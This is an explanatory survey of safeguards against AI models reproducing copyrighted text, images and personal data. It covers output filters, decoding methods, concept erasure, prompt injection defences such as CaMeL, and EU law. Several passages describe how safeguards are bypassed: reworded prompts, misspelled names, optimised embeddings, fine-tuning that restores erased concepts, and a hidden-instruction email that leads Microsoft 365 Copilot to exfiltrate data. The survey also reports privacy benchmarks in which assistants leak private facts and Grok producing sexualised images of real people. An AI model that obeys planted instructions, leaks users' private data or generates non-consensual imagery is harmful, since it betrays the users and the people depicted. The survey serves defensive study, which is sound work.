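GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has one of the oldest copy filters in wide use. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company added an option in June 2022 to block suggestions that match public code for 150 characters or more, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot that year with the option on. It stopped before completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but completed it when the prompt used a slightly different style, such as variable names in another language. Even without such prompts, Copilot's suggestions got past the filter when they changed capital letters or contained small mistakes.

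Copilot now compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. Users can have it discard matches or show them with a link to the original and its licence. GitHub says fewer than 1 per cent of suggestions match. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it can miss new code. Copilot also does not check suggestions that the user has edited. Some Copilot products cannot block matches and only show references to the matching code.

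Microsoft sells a separate service that scans any model's output for protected material. Its limits depend on the type of text:

| Material | What the service flags |
|---|---|
| News | More than 200 characters copied or substantially similar |
| Song lyrics | More than 11 words, or a substantial part of the song |
| Recipes | 40 or more characters of anecdote or creative description, but not ingredient lists |
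| Selected websites | More than 200 characters, from webmd.com only |
| Computer code | Matches with GitHub code indexed up to 6 April 2023 |

Novels are not on the list, although the extraction tests on Harry Potter concerned that kind of text. The lighthouse sentence has 136 characters, so even a verbatim copy would be below the limit for news. The code index is more than three years out of date.

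Google's Gemini stops writing and returns the code "RECITATION" when its output looks too much like existing material. Google Cloud defines this as a response flagged for "unauthorized citations", and Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says that the output "may resemble certain data". Neither explanation gives a match length, so customers cannot tell what the check will miss. The guide advises developers to make the prompt more distinctive and raise the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. These changes may produce original text or a copy altered just enough to pass the check.

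The check can also interfere with legitimate work. On Google's developer forum, a user called Daniel reported a high rate of these stops while processing legal documents, and asked whether including long passages of a document in the prompt made them more likely. When users need exact quotation, as a lawyer might for a clause, naming the source makes more sense than stopping the answer. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* says the coding assistant names its source when it quotes "at length" from a web page or existing code.

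### Looser matching and newer decoding methods

A filter can catch near copies by comparing how much texts share overall. Codeium's *Code Suggestion Attribution* describes one that reduces each piece of code to a fingerprint and compares the fingerprints, so an added comment or renamed variable does not hide a match. Codeium, which was selling the product, says this is more robust than exact matching over 150 characters. Looser matching also produces more false alarms, especially in code, where there may be only a few sensible ways to write a short function.

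Another way is to rewrite the copied parts. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, which uses a Bloom filter of 25-character runs to find quotations in a finished answer. It joins overlapping matches, has a language model reword the long ones, and checks again. If a long quotation remains after several rounds, the system can refuse to answer.

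The team tested BloomScrub on a small Llama model deliberately trained on newspaper articles. About 20 per cent of the model's answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters, and BloomScrub reduced this almost to zero. For *New York Times* articles, the longest run copied from the expected continuation fell from 542 characters to 54, compared with 73 for MemFree. The model still answered factual questions about the articles as well as before. MemFree sometimes damaged the grammar, because it forces a change at one word without revising the rest of the sentence.

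Guaranteeing a stricter limit of 50 characters would mean refusing about one in nine of the *Times* answers, because 10.9 per cent still had a longer quotation after rewriting. Many of these quotations contained long names, such as "Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has no acceptable paraphrase. The guarantee also covers only exact quotations from indexed works.

Other methods need no list of protected works. TokenSwap, which Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025) describe in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, takes the probabilities of common grammar words such as "the" and "in" from a much smaller model, which has memorised very little. All other words keep the large model's probabilities. Once the small model has chosen a different "in" or "the", the rest of the sentence tends to move away from the original. The chance that a memorised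 passage of $l$ tokens survives is at most

$$e^{-\gamma(1-\beta)l}$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of tokens that are grammar words and $\beta$ is the average share of the grammar words' total probability that goes to the likeliest one. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.6, the limit is 0.7 per cent for 50 tokens and about two in a billion for 200. In a stress test on a model trained 50 times on the same stories, exact copying fell from 83 to 0.1 per cent. On ordinary models, the reduction was up to tenfold. The method suits prose better than computer code, which has few interchangeable grammar words.

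He and colleagues compared several methods with their own, Anchored Decoding, which keeps a model's predictions close to those of a model trained on openly licensed text. They tested six pairs of models, aiming to remove three-quarters of the excess copying. The last two columns are for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Method | Pairs on which it met the target | Correct claims in biographies | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
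| Instruction not to copy | 0 of 6 | Target not met | None |
| MemFree | 1 of 6 | 37% | None |
| R-CAD | 4 of 6 | 37% | 2.0 times |
| CP-Fuse | 6 of 6 | 20% | 1.3 times |
| TokenSwap | 5 of 6 | 44% | 1.3 times |
| Anchored Decoding | 6 of 6 | 53% | 1.1 times |

R-CAD lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the protected passage is in the context. CP-Fuse balances two models trained on separate data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which is designed for two equally good models and here had one large and one small. MemFree took its list of blocked runs from a single retrieved passage, so it could not block anything if the search returned the wrong page. Instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text also worked poorly in the BloomScrub tests. It left the longest copied run from the *Times* unchanged, and on a second set of news articles the run grew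 from 314 to 575 characters.

Most words in an answer are unrelated to memorised text, so changing the model's predictions everywhere lowers quality somewhat without need. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) use a probe to detect when the model is reciting and correct its activations only at those points. They report about as much suppression as strong alternatives, with 10 to 100 times less computation than methods that optimise the model. *SCOPE* (2025) also works inside the model and targets meaning, because paraphrases and small edits can get past filters that block specific sequences of words.

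None of these methods can reliably decide cases that a copyright lawyer would find difficult. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten automated judges of similarity based on European copyright law. The judges were better at recognising very high or very low similarity than at settling borderline cases. The researchers wrote the test pairs themselves, so the results don't establish that the judges would agree with a court.

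Liu and colleagues doubt that better output filters will solve the problem while protected books remain in the training data and customers can fine-tune the model. But a host can run the same filter on a fine-tuned model's answers, so the objection applies mainly to open-weight models.

### Detecting personal data and blocking names

Developers can also run the detectors that mask personal details in training data on a model's answers. Google's Gemini has a stop code for this. *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, a documentation page for the independent software library GeminiEx, describes it as "Sensitive PII detected" (personally identifiable information). The detectors make the same mistakes on answers as on training data, but here each false alarm interrupts a user. A detector that recognises phone numbers also cannot distinguish a private person's number from a restaurant's, or from the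 user's own, requested for the top of a letter.

A company that knows exactly which data must not get out, such as its customers' account numbers, can check answers against a list of that data. This avoids most false alarms, but it also relies on exact matching, so it will miss a number written out in words unless the software converts it to digits first.

The crudest list contains people's names. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write "David Mayer". Willison (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Several of these people had complained that ChatGPT made false and damaging claims about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court. The block applied to the consumer apps but not to OpenAI's programming interface, so other companies'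 products built on the same models could still print the names.

404 Media reported that the error appeared even when a user typed one of the names mid-conversation, and that it ended the chat. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, an article by Benj Edwards reposted on Kowatek's blog, pointed out that ChatGPT would not sort a class list that included a pupil called David Mayer, and that anyone with that name would find the product harder to use. The article also noted that a website owner could stop ChatGPT from reading a page by putting a blocked name on it. OpenAI soon removed the block on "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that other names still caused the error.

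Blocking a name can quickly stop a false accusation. But because the filter matches only the name, it also blocks true statements about the person and statements about namesakes. It would miss the same accusation if the output referred to the person as "the mayor of" a particular town instead of by name.

### Leaks from mail, files and memory

An assistant with access to someone's mail and calendar can leak current facts that are not in its training data. Suppose a user who will miss Thursday's meeting asks the assistant to let a colleague know. The assistant finds a clinic appointment in the calendar and tells the colleague that the user is having a biopsy. A detector of names or numbers would not flag that sentence, which would be fine in a message to the user's sister.

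Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether sharing personal data violates privacy depends on who receives it. Researchers use the theory to test models by writing scenarios, deciding which facts belong in each message, and counting the other facts a model includes.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, found that in situations where people would keep information private, GPT-4 revealed it 39 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 57 per cent. *PrivacyLens* (2024), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, gave models tools and tasks such as writing an email. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39 per cent, even when told to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked directly whether sharing a fact was acceptable. An assistant's answers to questions about privacy are therefore a poor guide to what it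 will send, so developers have to test the output itself.

Newer models leak less in a single task, but the leaks accumulate over many tasks. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models detailed memories of invented users. GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1 per cent of the facts after one task and 9.6 per cent after 40. When the team ran each prompt five times, the figure reached 25.1 per cent, because the model leaked different facts each time. Telling models to be careful made them share too little in some cases and did not reliably stop the leaks. The *HEAMS* evaluation of 2026 found the same trade-off between leaking facts and leaving out useful ones.

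Attackers can cause such leaks deliberately. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that, when Copilot later read them, could make it send internal data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure. An ordinary output filter may miss such a leak because the data can leave inside a link or a file rather than in visible text.

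### Limiting what an assistant can read and send

*AirGapAgent* (2024), by Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google, protects personal data by dividing an assistant's work between two models. The first reads the user's task and all their data, and selects only what the task requires. The second communicates with the outside world and receives only that selection, so it cannot leak the rest. To book a restaurant, it might receive a name, a time and a nut allergy, but not the user's salary. In the team's test, an outsider's manipulative message reduced an ordinary assistant's protection of private data from 94 to 45 per cent, while the divided system protected 97 per cent. The outsider cannot influence what the first model selects, because the selection is made before they can send a message, but the model can still make the wrong selection by itself.

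A second approach controls where data may go. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues describe CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a short program before reading any mail or files. Another model, which cannot use tools, extracts information from those documents. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks this before sending anything. If a hidden instruction in an email changes the recipient of meeting minutes to an attacker, the software blocks the message because the attacker is not allowed to see them. In a standard test, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected assistant.

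Someone has to write the rules about who may see which information, and file permissions are often too coarse for this. A colleague may be allowed to open the user's calendar but should not read about a biopsy in the user's email. Before sending a sensitive message, the assistant can show the user the final text and the recipient. This catches obvious mistakes, but people who approve dozens of messages a day soon stop reading them, so approval works best when it is required only for new recipients or unusually private facts.

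## Image and video generators

Text filters rely on runs of words that software can look up, and pictures have no equivalent. Comparing pixels is unreliable, because two independent photographs of an empty blue sky can be nearly identical, while two drawings of Batman may both infringe despite sharing hardly any pixels. A generator can therefore reproduce a protected character without copying any stored picture. A user can also misuse a person's likeness without the generator leaking training data, by uploading a photograph of that person.

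Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which learn to predict the random noise added to training pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of several dozen steps, while the prompt guides the predictions.

### Memorised images

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that diffusion models can store individual training images. They took the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, or 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so a caption that gave nearly the same picture at least ten times probably indicated a stored image. Plain backgrounds caused false matches, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and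 judged similarity by the pair of tiles that differed most.

The team then compared the suspicious pictures with the training images. They counted an extraction if

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2} \le 0.15$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are corresponding colour values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG produces a difference of about 0.02. The team extracted 94 images by this measure and 109 when they also counted near-copies they recognised by eye. That is about one in 3,200 of the captions, although they had picked the captions most likely to work. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and 58 per cent were photographs of a recognisable person.

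Google's Imagen, a larger model than Stable Diffusion, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. This rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, which was measured on the top 350,000, because the top 1,000 are more extreme cases. But Imagen probably did memorise more, since it also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

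The test did not count a new, easily recognisable portrait of Barack Obama, because no training photograph closely matched it. A low extraction count is therefore not evidence that a model cannot imitate people or characters.

Later research confirms the role of repetition. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model can memorise the duplicated part of its training set while producing original pictures from the rest. *TACO* (2026) adds that very specific captions make a stored image easier to retrieve, and that a model may reproduce only part of an image. Tests that compare whole pictures can miss these partial copies.

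Video models seem to copy less closely. *VMDT* (2025) compared generated videos with training clips and found substantial differences for every model it tested. *VidLeaks* (2026) could still detect which videos a model had trained on. It requested the same scene several times and measured how much the background's behaviour varied between attempts. The background varied less in scenes from the training data. A clip's use in training can thus be detected even if the model doesn't reproduce a frame of it. Outsiders cannot run the full extraction test on most commercial generators, because developers rarely publish the training images.

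### Cleaning image sets

Removing duplicates is as useful for images as for text, but image sets can also contain material that is illegal to possess. LAION-5B, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion, lists the web addresses and captions of nearly six billion images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory described searching it for child sexual abuse images in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel used the dataset's scores for sexual content to choose candidates. Software then compared the candidates' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, so nobody on the team had to view them.

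Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprints identify only images the authorities already know about, and many of the links no longer worked. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 links to suspected abuse images removed. Removing the links did not change models already trained on the old list. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures.

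A model trained without known child abuse images can still produce new ones by combining what it learned from lawful pictures of children and of adults, so developers also try to remove sexual material in general. Stable Diffusion's developers did this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 4,703 prompts from a test of inappropriate content. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The filter may not account for the whole decrease, since the two versions differ in other ways, and version 2.0 clearly still produced many such pictures.

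### Protected characters and prompt filters

Many services block prompts that name a protected character, or rewrite them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested these defences on 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. The open-weight model Playground v2.5 produced about 60 per cent of the characters when prompted with their names, and about 48 per cent when prompted with 60-word descriptions that omitted the names. Even a request for a plumber from a video game tended to return Nintendo's Mario. Users can therefore get a protected character by accident, even if the service bans its name. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked the names but still drew some of the characters from descriptions.

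Image captions help to explain why. The most effective trigger words were those that appeared most often alongside a character's name in LAION's captions. Five of these words together worked almost as well as the full description, and 20 worked better than it.

He and colleagues then imitated DALL·E's rewriting step, in which a language model turns the user's prompt into a longer and more generic one. Its rewrite of "Mario" asked for an original character, but described one with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Rewrites that failed contained more of the trigger words than those that worked.

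A negative prompt lists what the picture should not contain. At each step, the software predicts the noise once for the user's prompt $c$ and once for the negative prompt $n$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon(x_t, n) + \alpha\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t, n)\bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\alpha$ sets the strength, often 7.5. Without a negative prompt, $n$ is empty text. The table shows results for prompts that named the character. The negative prompt contained the name and ten trigger words. The last column shows how well the pictures matched a general description such as "cartoon mouse", from 0 to 1.

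| Measure | Characters detected, out of 50 | Match with the general request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Both | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The combination worked on three other image models, but on the video model VideoFusion it only reduced the count from 28 to 11. The automatic detector was right 82.5 per cent of the time, so a count of four is approximate.

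The bigger limitation is that the service has to identify which character to exclude. Using only the words "copyrighted character" as the negative prompt made no difference. The experiment started with the character already identified, which is easy to do for Mario but much harder for the hero of a little-known comic.

### Checking the output

A host can also check finished images. Fingerprints catch near-copies of known images, but detecting a new drawing of a character requires a classifier that recognises the character in any pose. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a nudity filter, which users could easily switch off because the code was public.

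Generating a video takes a lot of computing, so it makes sense to check it before it is finished. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, trained classifiers to check the unfinished video during the denoising steps and stop generation if the result looked likely to be unsafe. The method was about 90 per cent accurate and used as little as a tenth of the computing on large batches of unsafe prompts. It can also work alongside filters on prompts and finished videos.

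As with text filters, that accuracy would be too low for ordinary traffic, where unsafe requests are rare, so most of the videos the method blocked would be harmless. The 403 people who labelled generated videos for the test set used the label "distorted or weird" most often, and few services would ban such videos. The overall figure is therefore only a rough guide to how well the method detects sexual or violent material.

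### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure changes the weights so that a model no longer draws a particular thing, such as nudity or an artist's style. It is the image version of unlearning, and it has similar weaknesses. Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), makes the model itself act like a permanent negative prompt. It trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for the unwanted concept $c$ becomes

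$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)\bigr]$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)$ is the original model's prediction without a prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". With $\eta$ at 1, the new target is −0.1. The artist's name used to raise the prediction by 0.3 and now lowers it by the same amount, so it steers the picture away from the style. Training takes 1,000 small updates and needs no pictures, because the model generates its own unfinished ones.

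One version of the method, ESD-x, changes only the layers that connect the picture to the words of the prompt. It removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist and barely affects other styles. Another version, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt does not mention it, so it is better suited to removing nudity. In the nudity test, ESD-u reduced the number of flagged pictures from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the model trained on filtered data.

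Erasing whole objects worked less well. Across ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6 per cent of pictures, down from 78.2 per cent, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings. Strengthening the erasure by raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 removed 92 per cent of nudity instead of 83 per cent, but increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7 to 34 per cent.

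Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not get around the erasure even if they had the weights. Later research, some of it by members of the same team, found that users could. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. In one test, they searched for a list of numbers that, used in place of a word, would make the model draw the erased concept. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept.

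| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

UCE, which edits the layers that read the prompt, and ESD-x had mostly cut the link between the word and the picture. STEREO, which trains against such searches, and gradient ascent resisted much better but damaged unrelated concepts. STEREO also looked weaker in another test, where the original model did the first ten of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO model did the rest. The erased concept returned 21.2 per cent of the time. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) likewise tests erased models with inputs derived from pictures, since text-only tests can miss this route.

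Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can bring back an erased concept, as it can after unlearning in language models. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), fine-tuning on 50 samples brought back erased celebrities in 16 per cent of cases. In another test, an erased car reappeared when the prompt asked only for an aeroplane.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning a model on four photographs of a dog could bring back an erased concept. After guns had been erased with ESD, this fine-tuning raised the share of test prompts for which the model drew guns from 2 to 24 per cent. With their own method, SHACE, the share rose only from 0 to 6 per cent. SHACE finds 30 attention heads (small units that relate parts of the input to one another) that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes, and does not alter them during erasure.

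The reason for this improvement is less certain. Protecting 30 randomly chosen heads gave a rate of 4 per cent after fine-tuning, so the choice of heads made no real difference for plain prompts. It did matter against an automated attack, which succeeded 16 per cent of the time with the stable heads protected and 42 per cent with random ones. The tests used old versions of Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues say that no current method guarantees protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

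Erasing a concept is also different from deleting a memorised picture, as *Finding DoRI* (2025) points out. A developer may want to remove one photograph of a singer but still let the model generate pictures of singers. Disabling the weights responsible for a copy stops the known prompt from producing it, but the model may still store the picture.

### Likenesses and characters in Sora 2

Concept erasure can suppress the likeness of a celebrity who appears in a model's training data, but it cannot protect a private person whose photograph a user uploads. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, released in September 2025 with a social app, relied on consent instead. People who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves moving and speaking, which let OpenAI check that they were real and present. They then chose who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission later. OpenAI blocked videos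 of living public figures who had not given this permission, and at launch it did not accept uploaded photographs of people. Its filters checked prompts, video frames and speech.

The rule did not cover people who had died, and users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased figures opt out. The actor Bryan Cranston also appeared in videos without his permission, after which OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that it had got past the identity check within 24 hours using public footage of well-known people. The check therefore made impersonation harder but was weakest for people with many recordings online.

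OpenAI treated characters differently from people. At launch, Sora 2 could generate many characters unless the owner objected, and users quickly filled the app with familiar ones from cartoons and games. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman promised owners more detailed control, closer to the permission system for people. OpenAI then blocked many more prompts, but 404 Media reported in November 2025 that users could still generate recognisable characters by describing them or altering their names. In He and colleagues' tests on older models, misspelled names had mostly failed to produce the character. A model that handles imperfect prompts better may therefore be harder to protect with a list of blocked names.

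### Grok and photographs of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in underwear or bikinis. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photographs posted online were enough to do this. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one analysis counted as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the French organisation AI Forensics examined over 20,000 of Grok's images and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. Most of these people were women, and 2 per cent appeared to be minors.

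X and Grok's developer, xAI, added restrictions in this order:

1. In the week before 14 January 2026, they limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to trace but did not restrict what they could make.
2. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied worldwide, to paying users as well.
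3. In the same announcement, X said it was blocking the generation of such images on its network in places where they are illegal.

These rules covered Grok's activity on X, and Gizmodo pointed out that they differed between tagging the Grok account and using the separate Grok tab. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

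OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts, so the failure came from the safeguards xAI had chosen rather than from a limit of the technology. However, the reporters found that the public Grok account had stopped producing such images in large numbers, which means the restrictions had worked where the most people would see the results.

In June 2026, a *WIRED* investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have predated the restrictions, but guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions,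 much as others had done with protected characters. It adds that Canada's privacy commissioner, in preliminary findings, had seen no evidence that the new limits were effective. Spider's Web's *Musk ma poważny problem. Grok przerabiał zdjęcia, posypały się pozwy* (2026) reports that by November, people whose photographs Grok had altered were suing the company.

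## What law requires and what it leaves unsolved

The people suing over Grok's pictures want courts to act after the harm. European law also requires developers to meet certain duties in advance. To apply it, regulators and judges have to answer technical questions, such as whether a model's weights contain personal data or copies of songs. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions within a week on whether weights contain copies.

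### Personal data in the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, correct errors in it and, under certain conditions, erase it on request. These duties apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights contain none, because they hold statistical relationships between fragments of words rather than records about people.

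The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, disagreed that December. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board concluded that training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights and that regulators must assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous, and so escapes the GDPR, only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from the weights or obtaining it through prompts, intentionally or not, is insignificant. The assessment covers every method someone is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

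The chance that a model reveals personal data has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. Google found no memorised text when it tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages. If those passages were a fair sample, the rule of three still allows for up to about 38,000 memorised sequences among the model's 12.7 billion, and some could contain personal details. VaultGemma's differential privacy is better evidence, because its guarantee also covers the sequences Google did not test. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures regulators should look for, and warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

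The opinion treats filters as weaker protection than changes to training. A filter can reduce the chance that a prompt extracts personal data, but it does nothing against someone who has the weights, so the developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on filters. A company that builds on another developer's model should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect later use.

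The opinion did not cover accuracy, which the Irish regulator had not asked about. The Austrian campaign group noyb had complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking all other information about the person. Later court decisions have mostly concerned the right to train. In May 2025, for example, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adult users' public posts. The ruling does not address how a developer could correct a false statement in a trained model.

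### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

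A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Companies can sign it to show compliance, and those that don't must show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training material. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users in the documentation. Their safety commitments include measures that hold up under jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model.

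The code sets no maximum attack success rate or maximum match length. Developers largely set their own thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them to the Commission. This suits a field in which tests go out of date within months, but it means two companies can both comply even if one's model is far easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is closer to a pass mark.

### Whether weights contain copies

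On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found the lyrics were reproduced both in the model, which had memorised them, and in ChatGPT's answers to users. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of large collections of material. The court accepted that this exception covered preparing the training data, but not the training itself.

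The judges did not think they had to understand how a model memorises. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it was enough that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that the models output them without deceptive prompting.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. Justice Joanna Smith found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

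The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Getty made a different argument from GEMA's. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, Getty did not claim that the model was or contained a copy of its pictures. It argued that British law did not require this, and that it was enough to show that making the model in the UK would have infringed its copyright. The court therefore did not need to examine evidence such as the roughly 100 training images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Those extractions suggest that there is no general answer to whether a model's weights contain copies. A model stores some works almost completely and most hardly at all, so a court needs evidence about the particular work.

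Both cases have gone to appeal. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The judge in London gave Getty permission to appeal, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026.

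If a model's weights contain an infringing copy, an output filter cannot cure the infringement, because the copy remains in the weights even if the filter blocks every attempt to reproduce it. The developer would need a licence or would have to retrain the model. If only outputs can infringe, a good filter may be enough. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that removing data from a trained model is difficult, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements.

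### What courts have said about outputs

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court is mainly about outputs. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because Gemini used its news articles in answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the opinion in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

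Szpunar advised the court to leave training aside because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training, which is hard to reconcile with the Munich ruling. But Szpunar (2026) warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on such hypothetical points are provisional.

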